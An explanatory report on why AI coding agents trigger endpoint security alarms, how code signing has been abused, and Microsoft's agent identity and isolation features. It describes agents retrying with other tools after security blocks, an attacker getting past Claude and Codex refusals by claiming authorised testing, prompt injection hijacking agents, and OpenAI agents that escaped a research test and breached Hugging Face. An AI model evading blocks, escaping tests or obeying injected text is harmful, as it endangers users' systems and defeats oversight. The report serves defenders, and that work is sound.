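# Signing and reputation systems for recognising AI agent activity

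## Why AI agents look like attackers to security software

Signing and reputation systems are two established ways of deciding whether to trust software. Signing lets a publisher attach proof of origin to a program, so that a computer can check who released it and whether anyone has altered it since. Reputation systems estimate trustworthiness from history, such as how widely a file has spread and what else its publisher has released. Engineers are now extending both to AI agents, software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions such as running commands or using websites. They hope this will let defenders identify which agent took an action and find its operator, the company or person that runs the agent and holds its signing keys.

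Demand for ways to recognise AI agents comes from developers' computers, where security software can mistake coding agents for malware. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor write programs, install the components those programs need, and run commands with the same rights as the person who started them. An agent asked to test a website while logged in may decrypt the login data that the browser has saved on disk. Password-stealing malware does the same thing, so endpoint security software (antivirus and its successors, which watch programs on a computer and block or report suspicious behaviour) has rules to stop it. When the agent triggers one of these rules, the developer's work halts and an analyst receives an alert for credential theft. AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, and 94.1% of them were noise, according to The Hacker News' *When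 the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026).

### How endpoint security software judges behaviour

Early antivirus products compared files with a list of known malware. This method misses malware that isn't on the list, and it cannot detect an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses the tools already installed. CrowdStrike, a security vendor, classed 82% of its 2025 detections as malware-free, and The Hacker News cites this figure to explain why the industry turned to monitoring behaviour.

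Security software mainly monitors processes, which are programs while they run. Processes start other processes, and the record of which started which, called a process tree, gives context that a single event lacks. For example, a shell, the program that executes typed commands, is suspicious if a word processor opens it but normal if an administrator does. Microsoft's *Client behavioral blocking* describes a system in which the antivirus program on a machine detects a suspicious behaviour and sends it, with its process tree, to a cloud service. Machine-learning models there classify the file or application involved within milliseconds. If they classify it as malicious, the software blocks it on that machine, and a feedback loop extends the block to other devices in the organisation.

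Vendors name these detections after MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A tactic in ATT&CK is a stage of an attack, such as stealing credentials, and a technique is a known way of carrying it out. The October 2026 edition lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for business networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The catalogue also includes advice on what to look for, such as system tools whose file name on disk differs from the name recorded inside the program, a common sign of disguise.

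A rule can run in blocking mode, where it stops the action, or in silent mode, where it only records a hit. Silent mode is useful for testing a rule before it can interrupt anyone. For example, the British vendor Sophos ran an updated behavioural engine silently among early-access customers before letting a small number of its rules block. Silent mode also suits activity that is too common to block but worth recording for an analyst piecing together a sequence of events.

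Coding agents give such an engine a great deal to record. An agent works in a loop where the model picks a command, the agent runs it, and the model uses the result to pick the next one. The security company Sysdig captured one session with five turns of this loop in ten seconds. The developer saw a single reply, but the session involved 64 program launches, several outbound connections and a process tree several levels deep. Endpoint software can log each launch, but the conversation that explains them takes place inside the agent. A SentinelOne executive complained in an interview that conventional endpoint products cannot see into agent platforms at all (Alspach, 2026, *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*). SentinelOne sells security products, so the complaint is partly a sales pitch, but endpoint software can indeed record an action without recording the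 reason for it.

### One week of alarms at Sophos

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, published in July 2026, provides the most direct evidence of how often, and where, AI agents trigger security software. It uses seven days of June 2026 data from the behavioural engine on customers' Windows machines, limited to rule hits that occurred downstream of an AI agent in the process tree. It counts unique machines, so a computer that trips the same rule a hundred times counts once.

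Credential access, the theft of passwords and login tokens, made up 56.2% of the blocking hits, and execution, the running of code in ways that intruders favour, made up 28.8%. Another 4.1% were in "Disrupt", a Sophos category that belongs to a stricter mode the product enters when a machine seems to be under live attack. Sophos support staff tell customers that a Disrupt detection typically means a hands-on intruder and calls for immediate action. In the June data, every Disrupt hit that the researchers examined came from an agent trying to run a program with a low reputation score, and none of the programs appeared malicious.

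A single rule produced 42.6% of the credential hits. It fires when a process decrypts the browser's stored data using the Data Protection API, which Windows provides to protect a user's secrets. Multiplying that figure by the credential hits' share of all blocking suggests that this rule accounted for nearly a quarter of the total, though the result is inexact because hits were counted per machine. One source of the hits was GStack, a widely adopted pack of add-on skills for coding agents, whose browsing skill decrypts the data while automating a browser session. Sophos calls this activity almost certainly benign but says the rule is right to fire. In a more troubling example, Claude Code shut down the running browser, started a script that read the browser's credential store, and also listed the credentials in Windows' own password store. Its user had switched off the agent's permission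 requests, a setting that Anthropic's documentation warns about.

In one episode among the execution hits, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official Python site with a built-in Windows utility that intruders often use for downloads, and Sophos' engine blocked it. One second later the agent tried again, saving the file to a different location. Ten minutes after that it ran several more variations and then, within three seconds, switched to a second built-in tool, which another rule blocked. The file was harmless and the episode was small, but it is probably important because well-behaved coding agents now routinely change tools after a block. That behaviour had been one of the better signs of a live human attacker, since a fixed script simply fails.

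Agents can also trigger a detection rule just by how they format commands. A Sophos rule more than five years old flags commands lightly disguised with a particular string-formatting trick. AI models happen to format commands in a similar way, so Sophos has narrowed the rule to reduce false alarms.

Among the silent hits, by contrast, 38.5% were for evasion (hiding from defences), 34.0% for command and control (the channel through which an intruder directs a machine) and 11.1% for execution. Sophos attributes the pattern to agents making network calls, starting child processes and writing command lines in ways that overlap with intruders' behaviour. Part of the difference from the blocking hits must come from Sophos' choices about which rules are safe to enforce, so neither set is a representative count of what agents do.

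Sophos describes the data as a "first-pass, short signal dump" and says that the shift in customer telemetry "is not large yet". It published percentages but no counts of machines or hits, so the data show which rules agents trip but not how often an agent trips one. A company would want to know that rate before deploying agents widely. Analysts also relied on their reading of context to label activity "benign". In one case, Cursor wrote a script to the Windows startup folder, a standard way for malware to survive a reboot. The engine blocked it, and Sophos could not establish what the script was for.

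### Three situations, one kind of record

That startup script could have come from a legitimate agent, an agent run by an attacker, or a hijacked agent, three cases that The Hacker News distinguishes in its account of the study.

Legitimate agents doing what their users asked are a common source of alarms, even among incidents serious enough to reach an analyst. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews 86 cases from the year to the end of June 2026 that analysts had tagged for AI involvement. Of these, 34 involved hostile activity, 25 came from harmless developer tools, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally.

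Attackers often run the same commercial agents as developers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos group recovered prompt histories that hackers had left exposed online, from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes one man's campaign of more than 1,000 sessions, in which Claude raised nine policy violations and Codex one. He got past most of them by presenting the work as authorised testing, which is also how real security testers describe theirs. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts attacks of this kind by ATT&CK technique. Sophos sorts the activity of developers' assistants by the same catalogue, so an ATT&CK label on an alert cannot separate the two.

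Nobody knows how common attacker-run agents are. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed case, in a year of incidents, of an agent carrying out an intrusion with minimal human help, but it cautions that AI assistance is often invisible in telemetry. Such agents certainly exist. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had conducted from end to end, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. When the company published *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026), it did not know which model had been used. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's and had escaped from a research test, and OpenAI later published its own technical report. No criminal was directing them, so the case does not fit neatly into a three-way division. But in every respect Hugging Face's defenders could observe, it was an attacker-run agent, and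 their records did not identify the responsible party, meaning the person or organisation that answers for what an agent did.

A hijacked agent is a genuine agent using its own credentials to follow an outsider's instructions. This usually happens through prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a project file, and the model follows it as though the user had written it. Scanners that look for known malware do poorly against these attacks. Malicious instruction files for coding agents are often syntactically valid text, and Google Cloud reports that scans of them frequently find nothing.

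Vendors disagree about what to do with an alert when any of the three could have caused it. The Hacker News suggests exempting a known agent's routine work from noisy rules, based on its process name, its working folder or the reputation of the site it downloads from. Elastic (2026) instead has a rule that raises any endpoint alert to critical, with a risk score of 99, when the process or its direct parent is a known AI tool, because the alert may indicate prompt injection. Both policies are defensible, but they would treat the same event in opposite ways. Elastic has also published a July 2026 case in which the telemetry fit an innocent explanation and a hostile one equally well.

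The situations can also overlap on one machine. *Codex Red*, by the security firm Huntress, describes an incident from the spring of 2026 on a developer's Linux computer. The developer complained to Codex about loud fans. Codex throttled the processor, which quietened the fans but left the cause, a hidden cryptocurrency miner, running. At least two groups of intruders were active on the machine, and Codex's own commands, including a routine check on the developer's web application, set off detections, as did the intruders' activity. Huntress analysts told the activity apart by reading Codex's session logs and chat history and matching timestamps, which they call necessary but time-consuming. The method also depends on those logs surviving, and the intruders erased more than 40 other log files.

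Canale and Soulis (2026) argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that better behavioural rules will not be enough to recognise AI agents. An observer can record a pair x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)) about a running program p, where β is behaviour (the process tree, the pattern of connections) and ι is identity (names, publishers, the remote services that it contacts). Two programs a and b are behavioural twins when β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector f that uses only β must return f(a) = f(b). If a is an agent and b is an ordinary automation script, the detector either misses a or wrongly flags b as an agent.

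Canale and Soulis rightly call the statement trivial, but twins are easy to build. On one Windows workstation, they ran 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads were twins that ran an agent's script but connected to a non-AI web service. Two simple behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. Canale and Soulis's own detector, which also checks whether the remote service is an AI provider, flagged none of the nine. The test is small and the two rules are crude. Canale and Soulis concede that a richer detector, such as one that uses the timing of a model's replies, might do better.

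Detecting a hijacked agent is harder than telling whether a program is an agent at all. The program, user account and AI provider may all be the same as they were an hour earlier, when the agent was working for its owner.

### Keys, certificates and reputation

If behaviour is not enough, stronger evidence of identity can supplement it, and on computers that evidence rests on pairs of keys. A party generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives out. It uses the private key to make a digital signature, a value that anyone with the public key can check. For data m, the signer computes s = Sign(private key, m), and a verifier runs Verify(public key, m, s), which fails if even one bit of m has changed. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these data, but not that the signer was the key's rightful owner or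 that the data are safe to use.

A public key is only a number, so the verifier also needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party, and a certificate authority is an organisation that checks the party's identity and issues the certificate. Code signing applies signatures and certificates to programs. Attestation supplies signed evidence about what software is running and where. It usually relies on a key kept inside a hardware chip, where the attested software can't access it.

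A reputation score estimates how trustworthy a file, publisher or agent is from its history and associations, without needing the publisher's cooperation. This puts anything new at a disadvantage, which may explain why harmless programs scored badly in the Sophos data. Revocation withdraws trust from a key, certificate or agent before it expires, for example after a theft, but protects only those who check for it.

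### What an agent's signature would have to prove

Sophos expects that some of its rules "will need tuning to account for known-good agent signatures". It does not define the phrase, and in detection work "signature" may mean only a recognisable pattern. A pattern based on names would be weak. Among the fake AI products in its casework, Sophos found a malware loader that was a repackaged copy of Claude Code's program file with its usual name, so a rule exempting processes by that name would have exempted the loader.

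A digital signature stops criminals from passing off their own software as Anthropic's, because they cannot sign it without Anthropic's private key. But most of the problem remains, because a developer, an intruder and a hijacker's victim can all be running the same program with the same valid signature. Many agents also run inside a general-purpose program, such as a code editor or the Python interpreter. Canale and Soulis point out that the signature then identifies the publisher of the host program, not what the host is doing.

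To distinguish a legitimate agent from one run by an attacker, a defender would need proof of who operates that particular copy, tied to the particular action. Recognising a hijacked agent would also require evidence of whose instruction led to the action, because a hijacked agent still has the right operator and keys. Some rules should apply regardless of either kind of proof. Sophos would keep blocking activity that is risky no matter who starts it. If an agent decrypts a browser's saved passwords, the defender could use perfect proof of identity to find out whom to ask about it, but the block would stay in place.

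## How code signing works and how it is abused

Microsoft introduced Authenticode, its system for signing Windows programs, with Windows 2000. Attackers were signing malware with it by 2003, so there are now more than two decades of evidence about how code signing fails. Much of that evidence applies to AI agents, because an agent's operator would depend on the same kinds of private keys, certificates and identity checks as a software publisher.

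### From the publisher to the user's computer

A publisher first generates a pair of keys and applies to a certificate authority, which checks the publisher's identity, charges a fee and issues the certificate. *Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) found one-year certificates on sale for between $60 and $499. Authorities also sell extended validation (EV) certificates, which require a stricter identity check. Windows 10 later began requiring an EV certificate for new drivers that run in the core of the operating system.

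To sign a program, the publisher's signing tool computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes, and signs it with the publisher's private key. The hash skips three fields in the file, including the signature itself, because these change when the tool inserts the signature. The tool then attaches the signature and the publisher's certificate to the file, usually along with the certificates used to verify the issuing authority.

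Many publishers also send the signature to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the result with its own key. With this timestamp, the signature can pass checks indefinitely rather than only until the publisher's certificate expires. Publishers use timestamps because they cannot easily replace every installed copy of a program when a certificate expires.

Time-stamping is free, and the authorities that provide it do not check what they stamp. Kotzias and colleagues sent seven of them 22 signed samples of malware and unwanted software, including some with revoked certificates and some whose signatures did not match their contents. All seven stamped every sample except two, which had the signature in the wrong place.

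The user's computer then has to decide whether to accept the signature. Microsoft's published rules come down to three main checks:

1. Windows recomputes the hash from the file on disk. The new value must equal h, and the public key in the certificate must verify s.
2. Windows follows the chain of certificates. An authority has signed the publisher's certificate, another authority may have signed that one's, and the chain must end in a root certificate that the computer already trusts. The publisher's certificate must also permit code signing.
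3. Windows compares the dates. If the certificate runs from t₁ to t₂ and the timestamp is t, the signature passes when t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂, however long ago t₂ was. Without a timestamp, today's date must fall within the period.

Windows can also ask whether the authority has revoked the certificate.

By default, Windows runs these checks on programs that arrive over a network or ask for administrator rights. If a program passes, the user sees the publisher's name in a fairly mild prompt. If it fails, the prompt warns of an unknown publisher, but the user can usually click through. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras found in *Certified Malware* (2017) that a badly signed program copied from a USB drive triggered no warning unless it asked for administrator rights.

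### What a valid signature proves

A valid code signature shows that the file has not changed since it was signed with a particular key, and that a certificate authority accepted evidence of whose key it is. The program may still be harmful, because the process does not require anyone to examine what it does.

Even an honest publisher's signature may cover less than a user expects. Windows programs load code from separate library files, and an attacker who puts a malicious library next to a signed program can often get the program to load it, which is called sideloading. The Hacker News' *ValleyRAT Backdoor Hides in Signed Adware That Users Add to Antivirus Exclusions* (2026) describes malware that is sideloaded by a signed wallpaper program and then runs inside a process that security software trusts. Rogue Authority's *Five layers deep* (2026), a malware analysis that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote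 for a personal blog, found the same technique used with a genuine copy of Microsoft Word. The malicious library there was also signed, with a new EV certificate in the name of a Norwegian chiropractic practice.

Coding agents have a similar weakness. They load add-on skills and instruction files that the signature on the agent's own program does not cover.

### How much malware carries a signature

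In an early large study, Kotzias and colleagues took 356,931 Windows programs from 2006 to February 2015, mostly from VirusShare, a public malware collection, and kept those that more than three antivirus engines had flagged. They grouped the signed files by publisher, using clues such as shared certificates and near-identical company names. Of the 142,513 signed files, 88% to 95% were "potentially unwanted programs" such as adware, depending on how they were classified, and the rest were malware.

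Of the signed unwanted programs, 99.8% used a certificate from a genuine authority, compared with 37% of the signed malware. Adware companies often apply for certificates under their own names, but malware authors need to hide, so identity checks seem to have hindered them somewhat. These proportions may partly reflect how VirusShare gathers its files, which Kotzias and colleagues did not know.

Much of the other signed malware carried a signature copied from another program. A copied signature fails the first check because the hash does not match, so it should be useless. Kim and colleagues tested this with five ransomware samples, each detected by 56 to 58 antivirus products. They made two altered copies of each sample by pasting on expired certificates and signatures from unrelated software, using a different certificate for each copy. They found that 34 products that detected the originals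 missed at least one altered copy, and three products missed eight of the ten. On average, the detection rate fell by 20.7%.

Kim and colleagues think this happened because antivirus products use signatures to decide which files to scan, and many products did not verify them properly. Two vendors confirmed the problem, and one planned a fix. The test is nine years old and the products have probably changed, but a scheme for agents could easily repeat the mistake. If a security product or website reads an operator's name from a signature without verifying the signature, anyone can impersonate the operator by pasting in its name.

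*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent measurement. It covers 3,216,113 signed malicious files, most from a security company and the rest from VirusShare, with samples up to October 2024. About 1.29 million had invalid signatures, and 1.91 million had certificates from publicly trusted authorities. Most of the files with trusted authorities' certificates were unwanted programs, and 228,206 were malware. Malware authors have been moving towards the harder methods. Zhao and colleagues report that samples signed with trusted authorities' certificates increased fourfold between 2010–2016 and 2017–2023.

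### Three ways to get a valid signature

An attacker who wants a signature that passes every check can steal a publisher's key, obtain a certificate under a false or borrowed identity, or pay a service to do the signing. Researchers usually see only the signed file, so they have to infer which method the attacker used.

Kim and colleagues used Symantec antivirus data from 10.9 million computers. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it, which left 325 signed samples. Of these, 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 certificates. If a certificate had also signed harmless programs, they generally judged that someone had stolen the key from a real publisher. If it had signed only malware, they suspected that a certificate authority had issued it to an impostor, and looked the publisher up in company directories.

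Zhao and colleagues relied instead on the reasons that authorities give for revoking a certificate, such as that its key was compromised or that it was obtained improperly. For certificates revoked as improperly obtained, the researchers searched a company register to see whether the named publisher existed.

| How the attacker got a valid signature | Kim and colleagues: 111 certificates | Zhao and colleagues: 11,797 certificates that signed malware |
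|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | 72 | 238 |
| Infected developer's computer | 3 | no separate count |
| Identity of a real company or person | 22 | 184 |
| Invented identity or shell company | 5 | 114 |
| Not classified | 9 | 11,261 |

Neither set of figures shows which method is most common. Zhao and colleagues could classify fewer than 5% of the certificates, namely those whose authorities gave a reason and those that shared a name or key with such a certificate. Kim and colleagues' rule may overcount thefts, because people who sell certificates to criminals sometimes sign harmless software first. *P wave of malicious code signing* describes sellers uploading such files to malware scanners to test their certificates, and reports collecting the certificates and correctly predicting some of the later abuse. Still, some of the thefts in the 2017 study were certainly real. All eight publishers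 who answered Kim and colleagues' emails said they had used the certificates to sign their own software.

The table omits signing services because a file signed by a service looks the same as one signed by the certificate's holder.

### Stolen keys

The best-known theft involved Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 and probably built by a state. It included device drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies, including Realtek. Realtek signed legitimate software with the same certificate both before and after the malware appeared. When the certificate authority revoked the certificate, it backdated the revocation to the date of the malware's signature, which also invalidated the legitimate programs Realtek had signed after that date.

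Victims often do not notice a theft. Five of the eight publishers who replied to Kim and colleagues had not known about the abuse, and one said that all its developers had access to the machines that held the keys. Zhao and colleagues found that 77.78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless software after the theft. Malware signed with stolen keys also stayed hidden for longer. It took an average of 66 days to reach VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, and be detected there, compared with 25 days for malware signed with certificates obtained in a real company's name and 39 days for malware signed with those obtained in an invented one.

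Attackers can sometimes get malware signed without stealing the signing key. A virus called Induc infected the computers of programmers who used the Delphi programming language and inserted itself into the programs they built. The programmers then signed the infected programs and shipped them to customers. Kim and colleagues found Induc on 93,016 machines in total, 180 of which belonged to developers.

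An agent's operator would probably find a signing key harder to protect than a software publisher does. A publisher signs a few releases a year and can keep the key offline in between. An operator that signs its agents' web requests needs the key available all the time on machines connected to the internet. If a thief copied the key, the thief's activity would be mixed with the operator's own, and the operator would have to examine its records closely to notice.

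Induc is the nearest equivalent to a hijacked agent. In both cases the right party signs with its own key, but the harmful content has already got in before it signs. Better key protection would not have stopped Induc and would not stop prompt injection.

### False and borrowed identities

By 2017, criminals could buy certificates from specialist sellers. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) identified four leading sellers after a search of 28 forums, four general black markets and dozens of other sites. A standard certificate usually cost $350 to $500, while EV certificates cost $1,600 to $3,000. One seller said he kept several publisher identities ready so customers could choose the name on their certificate.

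Another seller opened an online shop during the study, and the researchers wrote a program that recorded its stock every five minutes for 104 days. The shop was small but had a steady supply. It sold 41 certificates for a total of $16,150, often within a day of listing them.

To see whether the trade mattered outside the forums, Kozák and colleagues also collected 14,221 correctly signed malware samples from VirusTotal between April and November 2017. The samples carried 1,163 certificates, and about 45% of those with reliable timestamps had been used to sign malware within a month of being issued. This suggests that attackers were having new certificates issued for them, because stolen ones would vary more in age. Kozák and colleagues concluded that the black market had overtaken theft as the main source. Their case is plausible but indirect, and they could link only five of the certificates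 to the shop.

How sellers pass the identity checks is less clear. *Black Market of Code signings certs*, a set of slides on the same trade, offers the hypothesis that they use shell companies and impersonate real ones. The impersonated company need not make software. Kim and colleagues found malware signed in the name of a Korean delivery company, and the Norwegian chiropractic practice looks like a recent example. Such companies have no signing certificate of their own and no reason to watch for one issued in their name.

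An applicant can also use one identity to get many certificates. Zhao and colleagues found applicants who changed "LLC" to its Russian equivalent, swapped a capital I for a lowercase L, or inserted invisible characters. Industry rules require authorities to refuse new certificates to anyone known to have signed suspect code. But after the authority Sectigo revoked two certificates from one malware group in the study, the group obtained 16 more from Sectigo under fake identities.

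Attackers can avoid the identity check by breaking into the certificate authority. Kim and colleagues listed this as a serious threat in 2017 but had no case of it in their data. *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report, describes a case involving 75 stolen signatures, in which attackers got into a system at the authority DigiCert through a screenshot attached to a support request.

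A scheme for agents would need someone to check who operators are, which would be harder than checking software publishers. A certificate authority could at least be suspicious if a chiropractor applied for a code-signing certificate, but almost any business could plausibly run an AI agent, so the same application for an agent certificate would look normal. If the scheme issued identities cheaply to millions of small operators, it could not afford much checking. Black-market prices suggest that attackers would pay several hundred dollars for an identity that websites and security products trusted.

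### Services that sign for a fee

Kozák and colleagues looked for services that signed customers' files and found none in 2017, although an earlier report had described some. InstallCore, an adware platform, may have run something close to such a service. Zhao and colleagues found 251 certificates used for InstallCore that shared a single key but named 89 publishers in 26 countries. They suspect that the platform was applying for certificates and signing on its customers' behalf.

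By 2025, ransomware groups were using a criminal service that sold code signatures. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes the group that ran it, which Microsoft calls Fox Tempest and which had sold signatures since at least May 2025. The group abused Artifact Signing, a Microsoft cloud service that verifies a developer's identity and supplies certificates valid for 72 hours. Microsoft thinks the group very likely passed the identity check with stolen American and Canadian identities. The group created more than 1,000 certificates, using hundreds of accounts on Microsoft's cloud.

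Customers uploaded malware to the group's website and got it back signed. In February 2026 the group switched to giving them access to rented virtual machines with the signing tools already set up. It charged roughly $5,000 to $9,500, and customers who paid more moved up the queue. Customers did not have to steal a key, invent a company or learn how signing works.

One customer was Vanilla Tempest, a ransomware group that began using the service by June 2025. It used the service to sign fake Microsoft Teams installers, then bought advertisements that led people searching for Teams to counterfeit download pages. The installers planted a backdoor, and in some cases the attackers then deployed Rhysida ransomware.

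Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) announced on 19 May 2026 that the company had unsealed a case in a federal court in New York, with Vanilla Tempest named as a co-conspirator. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes the case as a civil action. The company also seized the website, took hundreds of virtual machines offline, tightened its identity checks and revoked more than 1,000 of Fox Tempest's certificates. It reports that criminals complained about losing access, but also that Fox Tempest tried to move its customers to another company's signing service. Nearly all of this account comes from Microsoft, which ran the service that Fox Tempest abused and has an interest in presenting the response as a success.

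Zhao and colleagues found that an unusually small share of Microsoft's certificates had signed malware, and suggested that Microsoft was highly effective at preventing abuse. Their samples end about seven months before Fox Tempest's service is known to have started. A low rate of abuse may therefore show only that attackers have not yet found a way to use a service at scale.

This kind of abuse is probably the most relevant to agents, because a company that hosts agents for many customers is much like a signing service. If it signs all their activity with one key, the signature identifies the company but not the customer who gave the instructions. The intruders who used Claude Code and Codex were customers in this sense. A defender who blocked the key would also block the company's other customers. The company could give each customer a separate identifier, but it would then have to verify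 their identities, and Fox Tempest got past Microsoft's identity checks.

### Hardware keys and shorter lifetimes

In 2016 the Certificate Authority Security Council, an industry group, published minimum requirements for code-signing certificates. One required publishers to keep private keys in secure hardware, such as a USB token, that can sign data without releasing the key. Microsoft told certificate authorities to follow the requirements from February 2017. When Kim and colleagues checked the policies of the ten largest authorities that year, only Certum complied. The situation has since improved, and Zhao and colleagues count hardware storage among the notable advances.

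Hardware storage makes a key difficult to copy, but it does not stop an intruder who controls the signing machine, or an impostor who received the hardware legitimately, from signing with the key. The sellers in Kozák and colleagues' study loaded EV certificates onto USB tokens and posted them to buyers. For an agent's operator, hardware would prevent thieves from taking the key, but it would have to produce thousands of signatures without a person reviewing each one.

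Shorter certificate lifetimes limit how long a thief can sign with a stolen key. They do much less against impostors, who prefer short certificates anyway. Zhao and colleagues found that 84.22% of abused certificates obtained directly from authorities lasted about one year, compared with 29.25% of those on harmless software. DigiCert's prices help explain the preference. It charged $539 for a one-year certificate and $1,536 for a three-year one, a saving of only about 5% a year. An attacker who expects to lose the certificate as soon as someone detects the malware has little reason to pay for more time.

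Timestamps also make short certificate lifetimes less effective. A 72-hour certificate limits when its holder can sign, but a timestamped signature still passes the date check after the certificate expires. Microsoft's published indicators include two Fox Tempest certificates that it first saw in March 2026 and last saw on 11 May, more than seven weeks later. This would fit signed files staying in circulation long after the certificates expired.

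Short certificate lifetimes force an abuser to keep requesting new certificates, which gives the issuer more chances to notice a pattern. Microsoft found that all the signing activity used an email address supplied by Fox Tempest and came from a very small number of internet addresses. Even so, the service ran for about a year, including eight months after Microsoft began tracking the group in September 2025.

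Short-lived keys should work better for agents' web requests than they do for programs. A website checks a request when it arrives and doesn't need to accept the same request a year later, so it can ignore any signature whose key has expired. Agent programs installed on a user's computer would still need timestamps to keep their signatures valid after the keys expire, so short-lived keys would help less there.

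Neither measure lets a company find out that someone has obtained a certificate in its name. For websites, public logs record certificates as authorities issue them, and site owners can search the logs for any they did not request. Code signing has no established equivalent. Kim and colleagues proposed a log of signed programs in 2017, and Zhao and colleagues were still recommending public records of issuance and signing in 2026. Designers of an agent scheme could require a log from the start, which would be easier than adding one later. The log would mainly protect companies that already run agents, because a business that has never applied for an agent certificate is unlikely to search it.

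## Signing and identifying agents on a computer

A code signature identifies the publisher of an agent's program, but it does not mark the program's actions. An operating system can mark them by account. Windows, macOS and Linux run every process under an account, which controls what the process can open and appears beside its activity in security logs. An agent normally runs under the account of the person who started it, so the logs attribute its actions to that person. Since 2025, Microsoft has been working on giving agents on Windows their own accounts and on requiring signatures for some of them.

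### Microsoft's signing rule and agent accounts

Microsoft published its principles for securing agents on Windows in October 2025, when it announced Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks and types in a user's apps. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says that an agent should have an account separate from the user's, start with few permissions, and gain more only when the user grants them. Agents that integrate with Windows "must be signed by a trusted source", which makes it possible to revoke and block malicious or badly behaved ones. A fourth principle covers privacy.

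The signing rule may not cover many of the agents that set off alarms, because a coding agent started from a command line needs no special integration with Windows. Shteinberg (2026) notes in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, a Microsoft product announcement, that local agents "run as ordinary processes". The principles also do not specify who counts as a trusted source. If a certificate from any public authority is enough, the ones that Fox Tempest obtained with stolen identities would have qualified until Microsoft revoked them.

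Microsoft had already announced a signing requirement for tool servers, which are programs that offer an agent functions such as file access or search through a shared interface called the Model Context Protocol. *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) lists five conditions for including a server in Windows' own registry of tools, though Microsoft says they may change. The developer must sign the server's code, give it a package identity, declare the privileges it needs and submit its interfaces to security testing, and the server must not change its tool definitions while running. The last condition matters because a model reads a tool's definition as text when deciding how to use the tool, so a server could otherwise show the user a harmless definition and later swap in one containing hidden instructions. The conditions don't apply to servers outside the registry, and a developer can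 usually connect a coding agent to those as well.

Agent accounts reached testers in late 2025. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a setting, off by default, that only an administrator can turn on. The setting gives each agent its own account and a separate Windows session, where the agent can work while the user does something else. The agent can ask for access to six of the user's folders, including Documents and Downloads, and the user can allow this always, never or case by case. Windows treats the agent like another person, so a user who tries to shut down the computer may get a warning that someone else is still using it.

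Microsoft's stated goals for these features include making every action of an agent distinguishable from the user's, and keeping a log of agents' activities that would reveal tampering. Giving an agent a separate account largely achieves the first goal. Microsoft says Windows "should" be able to provide the log.

### Process isolation and session isolation

In June 2026 Microsoft introduced a more general design called Microsoft Execution Containers. A developer or administrator writes a policy listing the files and network addresses that an agent may use. Windows enforces the policy from outside the agent, so the agent cannot grant itself more access. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two main kinds of container for the first release.

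Process isolation runs code, such as a script the model has just generated, in a restricted process inside the user's own environment. Microsoft recommends it for coding agents because it starts quickly and developers need a fast response to each command. Session isolation runs the agent in a separate Windows session under a different account, isolated from the user's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse. It suits long tasks that run alongside the user's work.

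Windows gives an isolated session either a local identity or a cloud identity from Entra, Microsoft's service for managing company accounts. It attributes all of the session's activity to that identity. With a cloud identity, a company can manage the agent's access centrally, much as it does for an employee.

Microsoft makes this promise about sessions and not about process isolation, so coding agents, which caused the false alarms that Sophos described, are among the least likely to get a separate account. Microsoft has a weaker measure in mind for them. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says that a coding agent runs in the user's session and that its processes and tokens "can be tagged for attribution". A token here is the record of an account and its rights that Windows attaches to a process. A process normally passes a copy of its token to any process it starts, so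 a tag on the token could follow the agent's work through several programs. However, the page says only that Entra "will help" to distinguish agents' actions from people's.

An agent with its own Windows account should also be unable to decrypt the user's browser data, because Windows normally ties that encrypted data to one user's account. This would prevent the most common false alarm in the Sophos data, but it would also break tools such as GStack that use the user's logins, so developers may well prefer to tolerate the false alarm.

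A company can separate an agent's actions from an employee's more fully by moving the agent off the employee's computer. Windows 365 for Agents, which provides cloud PCs for agents, was generally available by June 2026. Microsoft says the employee and the agent have distinct Entra identities there, so the audit trail attributes their actions separately.

### What has shipped

Microsoft released its Execution Containers in October 2026 without the feature that would let Entra tell agents' activity from people's. The announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, says the feature will come "soon".

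| Feature | Latest stated status |
|---|---|
| Agent accounts for Copilot Actions | Preview, off by default (December 2025) |
| Session isolation | Experimental, on preview builds of Windows (June 2026) |
| Execution containers | Generally available (October 2026) |
| Central policies for containers | "Soon" (October 2026) |
| Entra distinguishing agents from users | "Soon" (October 2026) |
| Defender discovering local agents | Generally available on Windows and macOS (October 2026) |
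| Defender blocking prompt injection | Preview on Windows (October 2026) |

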